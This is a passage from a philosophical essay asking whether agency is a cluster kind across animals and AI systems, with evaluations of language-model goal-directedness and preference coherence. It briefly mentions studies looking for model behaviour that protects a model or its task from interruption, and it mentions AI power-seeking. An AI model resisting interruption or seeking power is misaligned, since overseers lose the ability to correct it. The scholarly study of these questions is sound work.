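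In Martínez's toy model, one form has properties A and B, the other has C and D, and the two forms tend to be 200 to 300 metres apart. Finding B raises the probability of finding A in the same place and of finding C at that distance, although the two forms have nothing in common. Martínez leaves open what maintains such connections and expects it to vary from case to case.

The crow and the robot aren't two forms of one kind the way a queen and a worker are, because seeing a crow doesn't make it more likely that a robot is nearby. If the city sent robots wherever crows had scattered rubbish, seeing a crow would make it more likely, but that wouldn't make a robot more like a crow. Martínez considers a similar case, that of aphids and the bacteria that have lived with them for millions of years. He doesn't have to count each pair as a member of a single species, because a species can have further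 requirements, such as common descent and perhaps a single genome.

The crow and the robot could still share a kind under a simpler condition, that within each of them some agent-like properties make the others more probable. This is close to Slater's condition and has the same weakness with undiscovered properties.

### Do cluster kinds match the kinds of science?

Ereshefsky and Reydon object more broadly that Boyd's theory excludes kinds that scientists recognize and includes kinds that they reject. For example, microbiologists commonly treat bacteria as one species if their DNA is at least 70% similar by a standard test. They chose this figure because genetic and physical similarities tend to coincide at that threshold, and they define the species without reference to any mechanism. Many other kinds are defined by their function. Different stretches of DNA can do the job of a gene, so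 genes may share that job rather than a cluster of structural properties.

Ereshefsky and Reydon think that Boyd would have to accept some kinds that scientists reject. In their view, if two unrelated lineages happened to produce nearly identical organisms, Boyd would have to count them as one species, while taxonomists would count two. The same problem arises when a population has just split off from its parent species and hasn't yet changed.

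Wilson and colleagues had already answered an earlier version of the objection about lineages. Descent can be part of the cluster, so a cluster theorist can keep the two lineages apart by giving descent enough weight. This answers the objection but concedes that overall similarity doesn't determine whether the lineages belong to the same kind.

The bacteria example is a weaker objection than it seems. Ereshefsky and Reydon dismiss talk of an underlying cause as something philosophers add to the microbiologists' definition. Philosophers do add it, but if nothing caused genetic and physical similarities to coincide at about 70%, we would have little reason to expect the same in bacteria not yet studied.

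The functional kinds are the most relevant to agency. Wilson and colleagues count predators as a kind, but Ereshefsky and Reydon report the philosopher Elliott Sober's suggestion that predators share too few properties to form a cluster. The same may be true of agents. According to *functional kinds in the special sciences* (2020), a role is multiply realizable when things of different kinds, by some independent classification, can fill it. A crow's brain and a robot's processor clearly meet that condition, so a functional kind could include both. But as with predators, we might learn little else about something from knowing that it fills the role.

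Ereshefsky and Reydon would replace Boyd's theory with three conditions on a program of classification. Its rules for sorting things must serve its aims, its aims or its rules must be empirically testable, and it must not be falling behind its rivals. Classification by overall similarity fails the first condition, because it aims to do without theory but needs theory to choose which traits to compare. Phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, belonged to a classification that was testable but failed its empirical tests.

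On this view, the crow and the robot belong to the same kind if researchers who group them together make successful predictions that ornithologists and roboticists don't make separately. DiFrisco and Gawne's complaint that agency has no research program is therefore more serious for this view than for Boyd's theory.

### Inferences from the crow to the robot

The crow and the robot probably share a broad kind but belong to different narrower ones, just as a female gorilla is both a female and a gorilla. Belonging to the broad kind supports only some inferences, and the table gives examples.

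| Finding about the crow | Should we expect something similar in the robot? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It goes round a new fence to reach food | Yes | This is part of flexible goal pursuit |
| It stops other activities in time to feed | Yes, if the designers did their job well | Both have a limited supply of energy |
| Its strength, healing and judgement all decline when it starves | No | One metabolism supports all three in the crow |
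| A newly discovered structure in its brain helps it to find its way | No | The crow's ancestry and development don't apply to the robot |

The inference about the fence is safe but uninformative, since we assumed that the crow and the robot both pursue goals flexibly. The inference about energy is more useful, because anything that has a limited supply and must return to a particular place to refill it should turn back with more left when it is further away. Shea's argument that more goals require more coherence also applies whether an agent uses neurons or a program to pursue them. These inferences rely on a problem that the crow and the robot share, so they can hold even though the solutions have nothing in common. But sharing a problem doesn't guarantee that both solve it. Selection tends to remove crows that forage badly, while a badly designed robot may stay in use for years because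 it was cheap.

The crow and the robot also break down differently. If the robot's repair arm jams, it may keep collecting litter for months with its other abilities intact. A faulty software update from the manufacturer could make every robot of that model fail on the same afternoon, which no one could have predicted from studying crows.

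## Is agency one defining property, a profile of traits, or no kind at all?

The crow and the robot may belong to the same broad cluster kind but to different narrow ones. Alternatively, perhaps a single ability makes both of them agents, and their other traits are incidental. Perhaps "agency" is a label for several separate traits, and we should measure each one without looking for a kind that unites them. Or perhaps the concept is not useful to science. All of these proposals have recent defenders.

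### Modelling what an action would do

*Agency as a functional kind* (Davoody Beni, 2026) proposes that an agent's essential property is its ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of its actions. A crow with such a model could work out, without trying it, that a walnut dropped on grass won't crack, and fly to the road instead. Davoody Beni also calls this property super-explanatory, meaning that it explains why agents share their other properties. The kind is functional, so membership depends on what something can do, and it includes both artificial and natural agents.

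An animal's ability to predict the outcomes of its actions could explain several traits of agency. The animal can take a detour it has never taken before, which is flexible pursuit of a goal. It can pass up food now to get more later, which is planning. It can notice that one action would spoil another, which helps keep its goals consistent, and it can act before anything disturbs it. These links are a reconstruction, but they show why someone might prefer one defining property to a list of seven.

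Davoody Beni draws on the free energy principle, a framework that the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. It treats a living system as keeping down a quantity called free energy:

F = −log P(o) + D(Q(s) ‖ P(s | o))

Here o is what the system senses, s is whatever causes it, P is probability under the system's model of the world, and Q is its current guess about the causes. The first term is surprise, which is large when the system senses something its model makes improbable. The second measures how far the guess is from the best one the model allows. An overheated crow can lower F by improving its guess about its surroundings, or by moving into the shade, which changes what it senses.

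Lowering F from moment to moment doesn't require planning, since theorists can describe a cup of tea cooling to room temperature in similar terms. To plan, the crow has to evaluate things it hasn't sensed yet. It can do this by giving each possible action an expected free energy, which is the expected cost minus the expected information gain. Suppose going back to a familiar bin has an expected cost of 3 and would teach the crow nothing, while looking behind a new wall has an expected cost of 4 and an expected information gain of 2. Looking behind the wall has the lower score, 2 rather than 3, so the crow should do that. Only a system that models the outcomes of its own actions can make this comparison.

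Bacteria don't seem to meet Davoody Beni's definition if a "model" must represent what would happen if the system acted differently. When *E. coli* delays a tumble, the delay depends only on a comparison of present and past concentrations, and nothing in the cell has to represent what would happen if it tumbled sooner. One could use "model" more loosely and say that the cell works as if it expected a rising concentration to go on rising, but then thermostats would also qualify, since a thermostat works as if it expected the heater to warm the room. Davoody Beni intends the definition to be flexible and inclusive, which makes it harder to know which reading to choose.

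Excluding bacteria wouldn't refute the proposal, since a kind need not include everything that biologists have called an agent. But the strict reading may exclude many animals too. Dung distinguishes goal-directed control, in which an animal represents possible outcomes and how its actions lead to them, from habitual control, in which it has learned only which actions tend to turn out well. A rat that presses a lever because it expects food will press less once that food has made it ill, while a rat that presses out of habit will keep pressing for a while. The ability Davoody Beni describes seems very similar to goal-directed control, and Dung thinks it is unclear how widespread such control is among animals.

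A cluster theorist can also reply that counterfactual models explain only part of the cluster. They don't explain why an agent has a boundary or repairs itself. A crow can use a model to predict that it will starve if it stays where it is, but the model doesn't explain why starving is bad for the crow. A chess program models the consequences of its moves many turns ahead, yet it doesn't maintain itself, and losing a game doesn't harm it. Davoody Beni can count the program as an agent, but if the ability to model counterfactuals were super-explanatory for the whole cluster, we would expect the program to have the other properties too.

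### When the defining property is a mechanism

The single property and the cluster may be compatible. According to de Canson, the super-explanatory property of a disease is itself a mechanism, so a disease can have both. In multiple sclerosis, immune cells called T cells damage myelin, the sheath that insulates nerve fibres, and attract other immune cells that damage more of it. The affected nerves then carry signals badly. This process explains why patients may lose some of their vision, why scans show lesions, why drugs that suppress the immune system often help and why disability tends to increase.

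A cluster theorist could treat agency in the same way, although de Canson doesn't discuss agency. Predicting the outcomes of several actions, comparing those outcomes and carrying out the best action is a process with interacting parts, which is roughly what de Canson means by a mechanism. This process could explain why detours, planning and consistent goals occur together.

The mechanism would have to be the whole process and not just the model. De Canson's account of iron deficiency shows why. Many people have slightly low iron and no symptoms, and de Canson doesn't count this as a disease, because the shortage has no further effects. It becomes part of a disease, anaemia, when it reduces haemoglobin and the tissues get too little oxygen. Similarly, a computer at a dam might use a model of the river to predict how far the water would rise if it opened each gate. If the computer only prints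 the forecasts, the model doesn't help explain how the gates move, but it becomes part of a mechanism when the computer uses the forecasts to choose a gate.

The two views still differ on whether a member of a kind can lack some of the mechanisms. De Canson holds that two patients have the same disease only if the same mechanism underlies their illness, whereas Boyd allows members in which only some of the mechanisms operate. An animal that acted entirely from habit, but had needs, a boundary and flexible behaviour, could therefore belong to Boyd's cluster but not to a kind for which counterfactual models are essential.

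They may also differ about the crow and the chess program, which predict outcomes by very different means. De Canson allows some latitude in such cases. In one form of multiple sclerosis, the body repairs some of the damaged myelin between attacks, and in another it never does. Doctors treat these as one disease or two depending on their purpose, and de Canson accepts either choice. But no purpose would justify counting multiple sclerosis and heart disease as one disease, because no single mechanism underlies those two and nothing else. The crow and the program seem more like the two forms of multiple sclerosis. "Predict, compare and choose" is an abstract description, but it excludes an ordinary thermostat, while "act to reduce the difference from a goal" includes one.

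A cluster theorist can accept most of Davoody Beni's proposal as an account of one important mechanism, but has to reject the claim that nothing can be an agent without that mechanism.

### Profiles without a kind

Dung doesn't look for a defining property or a mechanism. He describes each system by its position on five dimensions.

| Dimension | What it measures | Has at least a little of it |
|---|---|---|
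| Goal-directedness | Seeking some states over others and, at a high level, calculating the value of possible actions | All living things, chess programs |
| Autonomy | Acting without a prompt and, at a high level, learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge | All animals, programs that learn to play video games |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without someone else's help | All animals, goal-directed robots |
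| Planning | Learning that one outcome can help to bring about another, and making plans over longer periods | Scrub jays, programs that learn from rewards |
| Intentionality | Acting for reasons | Humans, perhaps some intelligent animals |

The case for stopping at a profile is that it leaves nothing out. Someone with locked-in syndrome, who can move only her eyes, has almost no efficacy but may match anyone else on the other four dimensions. A cat can do far more to its surroundings but can't reflect on its reasons. Once we know this, asking which is more of an agent adds nothing, and Dung doesn't assume such questions always have an answer. He hopes profiles will help with practical questions, such as whether agency contributes to moral status and when AI systems might seek power. Those two questions may well depend on different dimensions.

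AI systems strengthen the case because their profiles can be so unlike an animal's. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, Crook rates a video recommendation program, trained to maximize the time users spend watching, on eight dimensions. The program rates high on goal-directedness and on structural coherence, meaning how well its parts work together. It rates fairly high on learning and flexibility, lower on autonomy and on coordinating its actions over time, and very low on having a body and on reflecting about its goals. The ratings are rough estimates, but Crook finds that the program's profile differs in shape from those of a bacterium, a human and an industrial robot.

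A profile only records what someone has measured, however. As with Godfrey-Smith's three dimensions, we can predict one score from the others only if the dimensions vary together. Dung doesn't claim that all five do, but he calls them partially related. He thinks that every living thing has at least a minimal form of the first three, and he expects the ability to plan over long periods to rise with general intelligence. A cluster theorist would try to explain such connections, so the profiles could serve as data for the cluster view.

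Crook's example also contains a small cluster. Developers often train all the layers of such a program at once towards a single objective, and Crook uses this to explain why its parts work together so well. The same training makes it pursue the objective. Two of the eight properties therefore occur together because they share a cause, although that cause is quite different from anything that happens in a bacterium.

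Crook's main argument even relies on a cluster of properties. People recognize agents mostly by their bodies, by movement that starts from within, by pursuit of goals and by consistency over time. A runner who meets a growling stray dog slows down because she expects it to respond to what she does. This usually works with animals, since those that look like agents also tend to learn and adapt. The recommender can learn and adapt too, but nothing about its appearance puts people on guard. Crook thinks this helps explain how it can harm them, for instance by keeping them watching when that conflicts with their considered goals. If the inference from visible to hidden properties usually works for animals, something must connect the two. The cluster theorist can say that this connection doesn't extend to the recommender. But if it holds only among animals, it may have more to do with their shared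 ancestry than with agency.

A system's profile also depends on which dimensions are used. Dung includes learning under autonomy, while Crook makes it a separate dimension and adds one for having a body. A known mechanism would give a reason to choose one list over another, since the best list would contain the properties that the mechanism connects. The cluster theorist doesn't yet have such a mechanism for agency in general, so can't claim that the seven agent-like properties are any less of a compromise.

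### Four meanings of "agent"

Samir Okasha gives a different reason to doubt that there is a single cluster. He distinguishes four things that people mean by "agent":

- A minimal agent does things, in the sense that the immediate cause of its behaviour is inside it. A rat that reaches for a lever is one, but not when a scientist moves its paw.
- An intelligent agent, as AI researchers use the term, senses its surroundings and changes its behaviour in response.
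- A rational agent, as economists use the term, chooses consistently, so that it behaves as if it were maximizing a quantity called utility.
- An intentional agent acts on its beliefs, desires and intentions.

The four meanings apply to very different groups. A beating heart is a minimal agent, while a thermostat and an immune system are intelligent agents. Butterflies choose where to lay their eggs, so they might be rational agents. Intentional agents include people and possibly some other animals. A list of agent-like properties that draws on all four traditions could be several lists joined together.

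These meanings are more closely related than the two meanings of "bank". Okasha regards the minimal one as the least demanding and the intentional one as the most demanding. Something that acts on its beliefs will normally also respond to its surroundings and produce its own behaviour. But this mostly supports inferences in one direction. We can infer that an intentional agent is also a minimal one, but we can't infer whether a heart has beliefs from the fact that it is a minimal agent. The ordering by demandingness is also imperfect, because people act on their beliefs and still choose inconsistently.

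A cluster theorist therefore has to say which sense of agency they mean. Okasha thinks the intelligent sense is closest to what biologists mean when they say that organisms really are agents. He adds that none of the four senses captures autonomy, which seems to distinguish an organism from its own immune system. This suggests that a cluster theorist should start from the intelligent sense and look for whatever holds the other properties together in organisms.

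In Quanta Magazine, Okasha also separates the claim that organisms are agents from the claim that they merely act as if they were. Evolutionary biologists often find it useful to treat an animal as if it were trying to maximize its reproductive success. The usefulness of this description isn't evidence for a cluster, because it can conveniently describe the results of selection even if the animals share no internal mechanism.

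### A concept without results

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne think that biologists don't need the concept of agency. In *Biological agency*, they report that there is no empirical evidence that the agency perspective can advance experimental research. In their view, feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection and work at several scales explain the same phenomena better.

DiFrisco and Gawne's argument depends largely on how we find out what an organism's goals are. If any state reached despite disturbances counted as a goal, death would be a goal of every animal, and staying near the ground would be a goal of every rock. They conclude that we need some evidence of a goal besides the outcome. Natural selection can provide it, because we can ask which outcomes helped an organism's ancestors to reproduce. People can also tell us what they want. Beyond this, they see nothing common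 to yeast, ferns and mammals that a general notion of agency would explain. To say that an organism did something because of its agency would be circular.

This is a problem for the cluster view, which uses much the same behavioural test for flexible pursuit of goals. The cluster view has to answer it by appealing to mechanisms. A hungry fox has brain circuits that respond to the hare and steer the fox towards it. Nothing in the fox detects how far it is from dying and acts to reduce that distance. As Ball points out in his reply to DiFrisco and Gawne, we can detect the processes that guide a chase whether or not the chase succeeds. So there can be evidence of a goal apart from the outcome, at least where biologists understand the mechanism.

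Ball thinks DiFrisco and Gawne make a category error by treating agency as a rival explanation rather than a phenomenon that needs explaining. Biologists could describe photosynthesis entirely in terms of light absorption, electron transfer and the splitting of water, but nobody concludes that photosynthesis isn't real. Natural selection also doesn't settle what a particular animal will do. Foxes evolved to chase hares, but a given fox may stay with its young or not be hungry enough to hunt. Ball wants a theory of agency to explain how organisms combine such considerations.

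The comparison with photosynthesis is a little generous. Biologists know the mechanism of photosynthesis in detail and can use it to predict what a leaf will do in dim light, but Ball accepts in Quanta Magazine that nobody has a proper theory of agency yet. Henry Potter told the magazine that the main way to make agency a scientific concept would be to develop empirical indicators of its different dimensions. Ball suggests one connection that biologists could test. He doubts it is a coincidence that organisms that seem to show more agency also have molecular pathways more open to the influence of context. If such a correlation held up after allowing for common ancestry, it would begin to answer DiFrisco and Gawne.

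DiFrisco and Gawne also object to the idea that bacteria have human agency to a lesser degree. The wingless ancestors of birds did not fly to a lesser degree, and saying that they did would not help to explain how flight evolved. A cluster theorist doesn't need to make this kind of claim, and can say instead that bacteria have some agent-like properties but cannot plan, just as a biologist can say that some dinosaurs had feathers and light bones but could not fly.

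Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, take a middle position. To test whether something is even a candidate for having goals, they imagine moving it elsewhere in its normal environment and ask whether it could still maintain itself and reproduce. Most organisms could, and so could a honey bee colony, as beekeepers who move hives know. A kidney would fail unless a surgeon reconnected it, and a human gene moved to a random place in the nucleus would generally not be copied. Some stretches of DNA, called autonomous retrotransposons, pass the test because they carry the instructions for the proteins that copy them to new places in the genome.

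Passing the test doesn't make something an agent, and Bourrat and Barron decline to say which candidates really have goals. They treat the usefulness of explaining something by its goals as a separate question. Such explanations can be shorter than a full account of the mechanism and can suggest what to look for, but they can also leave out important details. This conclusion is more moderate than DiFrisco and Gawne's, but it gives the cluster theorist only limited support, because a convenient shorthand may not support any conclusions about organisms biologists haven't studied.

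### Agency as something people ascribe

DiFrisco and Gawne still look for agency in the organism. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, argue that people ascribe agency to one another, and sometimes to machines, in particular social situations, and that it is not a property an individual has.

Timaite and Castelle draw on anthropology and sociology. Some languages, for instance, mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell", which gives anthropologists a way to study whom and what speakers treat as an agent. People who share a language can still disagree. In a 2024 study that Timaite and Castelle cite, some people who talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not. Timaite and Castelle conclude, against Alan Chan and colleagues, that it makes no sense to say that AI systems have "increasing agency". Chan and colleagues' work is also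 the source of Dung's dimensions of efficacy and planning. Timaite and Castelle also think such talk is convenient for companies, which could blame an "agent" for harm that their own decisions caused.

Some categories do work as Timaite and Castelle describe. A banknote is money because people accept it as money, not because of its physical properties. Being answerable for harm may be similar, since a company can owe damages because the law treats it as a person. A cluster theorist can accept all this and still deny that it covers every use of "agent". Bacteria swam towards food long before anyone existed to ascribe agency to them. Belonging to the cluster also doesn't settle who is to blame. If a dog bites a visitor, the owner may have to pay damages, however strongly the dog qualifies as an agent.

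Treating something as an agent can also change it. If customers treat a program as an agent, its developers have a reason to give it longer tasks and more freedom, so later versions may acquire more agent-like properties. Hacking made a similar point about kinds of people, and Boyd's answer, that such effects have ordinary causes, applies here too.

### Utility maximization and the money pump

Another argument against treating agency as a natural kind comes from discussions of AI safety. In that field, "agent" often suggests something that maximizes utility: it ranks all possible outcomes on one numerical scale and chooses the action with the highest expected score. People don't behave like this, because their behaviour comes from a mix of impulses, emotions and habits. If we think of agency as a natural kind, we may take the perfect maximizer to be the true agent and everything else to be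 a flawed copy. We may then expect, without good reason, that advanced AI will approach that ideal.

Defenders of the ideal support it with the money pump argument. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples. If she has an apple, she will pay a cent to exchange it for a cherry, another cent to exchange the cherry for a banana, and a third to exchange the banana for an apple. She is then back where she started but three cents poorer, and the cycle can repeat. An agent that maximized utility could not be exploited in this way.

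This shows what is wrong with circular preferences. To get a utility scale, defenders of the ideal must also assume that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options, an agent either prefers one or counts them as equal. Derek Parfit thought that some goods are only roughly comparable. Someone might prefer being a good writer to being a mediocre one, but have no preference between being a good writer and being a good lawyer. She needn't regard the two careers as exactly equal, because a small rise in a lawyer's pay might not make her prefer law.

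At first sight, incomplete preferences are open to exploitation too. A good writer who doesn't prefer writing to law might agree to become a lawyer. If she also has no preference between law and being a slightly worse writer than she was, she might then agree to become that worse writer. She would end up with something she likes less than what she started with.

She can avoid this by changing careers only when she strictly prefers the new one. Each change is then an improvement by her own standards. As long as her strict preferences are consistent, no series of such changes can leave her worse off than when she began, apart from any fees she chose to pay for an improvement. She never has to rank writing against law. The rule is rather short-sighted, because it would stop her from spending a year as a lawyer even if that were the only way to become a better writer. But she could allow for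 this by comparing whole plans according to where they lead, and she still wouldn't need a complete ranking.

Almost any behaviour maximizes some sort of utility, so the fact that hers does too doesn't show that she fits the ideal. We could assign a value of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and she would be a perfect maximizer. The ideal would follow only if the threat of exploitation forced her to rank all outcomes on a single numerical scale, and it doesn't.

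A cluster theorist can accept this argument, because utility maximization isn't one of the agent-like properties. Coherence among goals is one, but it requires only that an agent not keep undoing its own work, and something could lack it and still be an agent. The argument is an objection to a particular ideal of agency. To conclude that agency is not a natural kind, one also has to assume that a natural kind needs either a clear boundary or one clear property that comes in degrees. That assumption is too strict, since it would exclude most biological species. If the standard is whether a category is useful for explanation and prediction, agency may do as well as many other categories in biology.

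Critics of the ideal prefer to see agency as built up from capacities such as maintaining a boundary, modelling oneself and processing information. This is close to the cluster view, but it leaves out the mechanism that explains why the capacities occur together.

### Observations that would favour each rival

The strongest support for Davoody Beni's view would come from cases in which the ability to model outcomes appears or disappears by itself. Suppose animals in several separate lineages acquired this ability first and the other agent-like properties soon after. Suppose also that damage to this ability weakened all the other properties, while damage to any one of them had little effect on the rest. A single property would then explain agency better than a cluster with several mechanisms, because a cluster theorist would expect damage to at least some of the other properties to have wider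 effects too.

To test the profile view, researchers could rate a large and varied set of systems as high or low on each of Dung's five dimensions, which gives 32 possible combinations. If half the systems scored high on each dimension and the dimensions were independent, each combination would appear in about 3% of systems. The profile view would be the better one if the results stayed near that figure after researchers allowed for common ancestry and shared design. A few very common combinations would favour the cluster view, provided researchers could identify what caused them.

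The same ratings might reveal two unrelated clusters. One could include properties such as having a boundary, self-repair and being open to harm, and the other modelling, planning and consistency. Okasha's doubts would then be justified, and "agent" would be like "jade", which turned out to name two different minerals.

DiFrisco and Gawne's view suggests a test of whether the concept of agency is useful. Two teams of biologists could predict what an unfamiliar organism will do next, using the same information about its evolution and known mechanisms. One team would also use generalizations about agents. If that team's predictions were no more accurate over many organisms, biologists would have little reason to keep the concept.

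For Timaite and Castelle, the telling cases would be identical copies of one AI system in different social settings. Suppose that people treated one copy as an agent and another as a tool, and that this treatment predicted each copy's later behavior better than anything researchers could learn about the system itself. Agency would then look much more like money, which depends on how people treat it, than like a species.

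The worry about utility maximization is the easiest to test. Researchers could describe the same AI system to two groups of forecasters, calling it an agent for one group and a program for the other, and ask both how consistently it would pursue its goals. If the first group regularly expected more consistency than the system showed, and the second group did not, the word "agent" would be misleading people as the critics fear.

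## Do agent-like properties occur together in AI systems?

If AI systems belong to an agency cluster, a system with one agent-like property should be more likely to have the others, and the properties should continue to occur together when something disturbs the system. Most of the evidence concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Developers turn a language model into an agent by letting it use software tools and respond to the results over many steps.

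Researchers have measured how well models pursue goals and how consistent their preferences are. They have also looked for behaviour that protects a model or its task from interruption, which is the closest they come to studying self-maintenance. None of the studies discussed here measures all seven agent-like properties in the same systems, and none tests whether anything can go well or badly for a model.

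Correlations between agent-like properties are hard to interpret because models differ in general ability. If newer models do better than older ones at everything, planning will correlate with coherence across models, but also with knowledge of geography. A correlation supports the cluster view only if it remains after controlling for general ability.

### Reynolds's stability indices

*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) treats general intelligence as a cluster kind, made up of abilities such as reasoning and memory and the mechanisms that keep them together. It responds to a framework by Hendrycks and colleagues that tests an AI system once in each of ten areas and weights them equally. Reynolds would give more weight to abilities that others depend on, and would test whether abilities last, because a high score may depend on conditions that soon change.

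His profile index measures whether a system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives a disturbance. Evaluators test all ten areas, disturb the system and test it again. They might wait a week and start a new session, take away its search tools or reword the questions. For each disturbance j, they calculate the correlation rⱼ between the ten scores before and the ten scores after. Correlations don't average well as they stand, so Reynolds uses Fisher's transformation, which puts them on a more suitable scale, and then converts the mean back:

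r̄ = tanh(mean of arctanh(rⱼ))

profile index = (1 + r̄)/2

Suppose three disturbances give correlations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their transformed values are about 1.47, 1.10 and 0.55, with a mean of 1.04. Converting this back gives an average correlation of about 0.78, so the index is about 0.89. Reynolds suggests treating an index of 0.85 or more as robust.

He describes an index of 0.5 as halfway to random reorganization, but by his formula it means that the old and new scores are uncorrelated. He calls a profile highly brittle if its index is below 0.3, but that requires an average correlation below −0.4, so the system's strengths would tend to become its weaknesses. A system could lose its original profile completely and still score well above that threshold.

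The index also does not measure overall decline. If every score falls by half, the pattern is unchanged and the index is 1. Reynolds therefore reports the index with the ratio of the average score after the disturbance to the average before, which is 0.5 in this case.

A second index measures durable learning. Evaluators teach a system something, test it immediately, and test it again in new sessions after one, three and seven days, without tools or notes. If it scores 0.8 at first and then 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, it has kept 75%, 50% and 25% of its first score, an average of 0.5 for that item. This method can credit a system with learning it has lost. If a system would have scored 0.6 before the lesson, scores 0.8 right after it and scores 0.6 again a week later, it has forgotten what it was taught, but its retention on that test is 75%. Subtracting the pre-lesson score from all the later scores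 would correct this.

The third index measures error correction. The system attempts a task several times, with feedback after each attempt. Reynolds multiplies the proportional fall in errors from the first attempt to the last by one minus a penalty for getting worse along the way. Suppose the error rate over five attempts is 80%, 50%, 60%, 30% and 20%. Errors fall by three quarters overall. The changes between attempts add up to 80 percentage points, of which 10 were increases, so the penalty is 10/80, or 0.125, and the index is 0.75 × 0.875, or about 0.66.

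Reynolds combines the three indices by multiplying them and taking the cube root. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 combine to just under 0.55, while their ordinary average is 0.67. He chose this method because he thinks strength in one kind of stability can't fully make up for weakness in another.

All the scores in his paper are illustrative, but he makes testable predictions. One is that if two models reason equally well today, the one with poor durable learning will do worse on new reasoning problems after three days. This seems doubtful for a model whose internal settings stay fixed after training, since it should reason just as well in a new session three days later. The delay should matter only where the model relied on something from the earlier session.

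### From intelligence to agency

Reynolds's proposal is about intelligence, so applying it to agency would require several changes. Agent-like properties would have to replace the ten areas. Reynolds bases his weights partly on decades of human intelligence testing, and there is no comparable record for properties such as integration or coherence among goals. The disturbances would also have to threaten agency. For example, evaluators could block a system's usual route to a goal, interrupt it halfway through a task, or bring two of its goals into conflict.

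Researchers would also have to decide where the system ends. Reynolds evaluates a single model and treats its tools as outside supports. He imagines two models that both score 80% at retrieving information. One falls to 45% when its supports are cut back and to 20% without them, while the other falls only to 70% and then 65%. He thinks the first model's score mostly measured the supports. Treating a tool as an outside support is reasonable when the tool is a database that someone else maintains. But an agent may write and correct its own notes. By Barandiaran and colleagues' test, something that both supports a system and depends on it is part of the system, so taking those notes away would be more like damaging the agent than testing it fairly.

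The profile index has a more basic limitation: it follows one system through disturbances, which doesn't show whether properties occur together. A system with excellent coherence and no other agent-like property could keep exactly that profile and score 1. Testing co-occurrence requires comparing many systems or changing one property and measuring the others. The index also works badly for the best agents. If a system scored 0.9 on all seven properties, its scores would have no variation to correlate, and the index would be undefined. If the scores were nearly equal, small measurement errors would largely determine the result. Reporting how much each property changes would be simpler.

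### Goal-directedness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated how well a model pursues a goal from how capable it is. They defined goal-directedness as

(actual result − random result) / (result with full use of the model's abilities − random result)

For example, suppose random choices would produce a 15 cm tower, a model's abilities would allow a 19 cm tower, and the model builds a 17 cm tower. Its goal-directedness is 2/4, or 0.5. Everitt and colleagues estimated eight models' abilities by testing each ability separately. They then gave the models tasks that combined these abilities, such as measuring blocks with an inaccurate ruler and building the highest possible tower from two of the blocks.

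Most of the models didn't make full use of their abilities. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks. Except for Google's Gemini models, the more goal-directed ones were also more likely to rebuild a fallen tower. This is modest evidence that two aspects of goal pursuit, making full use of one's abilities and persisting after a setback, occur together for reasons other than general ability.

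The same study found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at carrying out a plan they were given, but did no better than the other models when they also had to make the plan. These results are now mostly of historical interest, because the newest model tested was from early 2025 and agents of late 2026 handle far longer tasks. The definition is still useful, because a cluster theorist needs a measure that doesn't simply rise with ability.

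Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested how well goal pursuit survives changes in the surroundings. They had one fairly small model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate mazes drawn as text. Its moves got worse as the mazes became larger or more crowded with walls. Its performance did not differ significantly when the researchers rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start with the finish, so the model was responding to the problem rather than to how a particular maze looked.

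They then added a locked door and a key. The model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards it. In another maze with two equally short paths, one of which contained a useless key, it collected the key in 67% of runs. The model therefore pursued the goal reliably but was also drawn to an object that no longer served that goal. A rat that presses a lever out of habit behaves similarly.

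Arghal and colleagues also used the model's internal activity to reconstruct a rough map of the maze and some of the moves the model was about to make. Its actions were mostly consistent with these reconstructions, so goal pursuit and a simple form of planning occurred together in this model. The distraction by the key is evidence about how the properties can separate, but not about a lasting weakness of language models, because larger models may well ignore the key.

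### Preferences that hold up under variation

Coherence among goals is easier to study if a model has stable preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that models' preferences become more coherent as models get larger. When researchers offered models pairs of outcomes, larger models chose more decisively and were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. For the largest models, the probability of such a cycle was below 1%. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports similarly coherent preferences in seven newer models. For each model and topic, researchers used some of the model's choices to construct a single ranking. On average, these rankings correctly predicted 94.4% of the choices that had not been used to construct them.

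These results show that models rank a fixed list of outcomes quite consistently. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested whether this consistency holds when the outcomes change slightly. They took statements from the earlier research and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. For example, a statement about religious freedom could range from permission to pray at home to full freedom of public worship. They kept 100 of these sets after checking that another model agreed with the order. They then asked models to choose between each version and each of 30 unrelated statements, with 20 trials per pair.

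A model passes this test on a ladder and a comparison statement if it never chooses a better version over the statement less often than it chooses a worse one. Across 16 model configurations, the average pass rate was only 59.5%. When the models compared two versions directly, they chose the better one 97.3% of the time, so confusion about the ladders doesn't explain the low pass rate. A model could prefer the fifth version to the fourth and still choose the fourth more often when the alternative was the comparison statement.

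Coherence did not rise steadily with model size. The mid-sized GPT-5.4-Mini passed more often than the full GPT-5.4, whether or not the models reasoned before answering. Ministral-3B, a much smaller model, passed 58.2% of the time without reasoning, almost the same rate as GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Coherence and general ability therefore did not always rise together. Reasoning raised the pass rate in five of the six models tested both ways.

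| Model | Pass rate without reasoning | Pass rate with reasoning | Significant upward trend without reasoning | Significant upward trend with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
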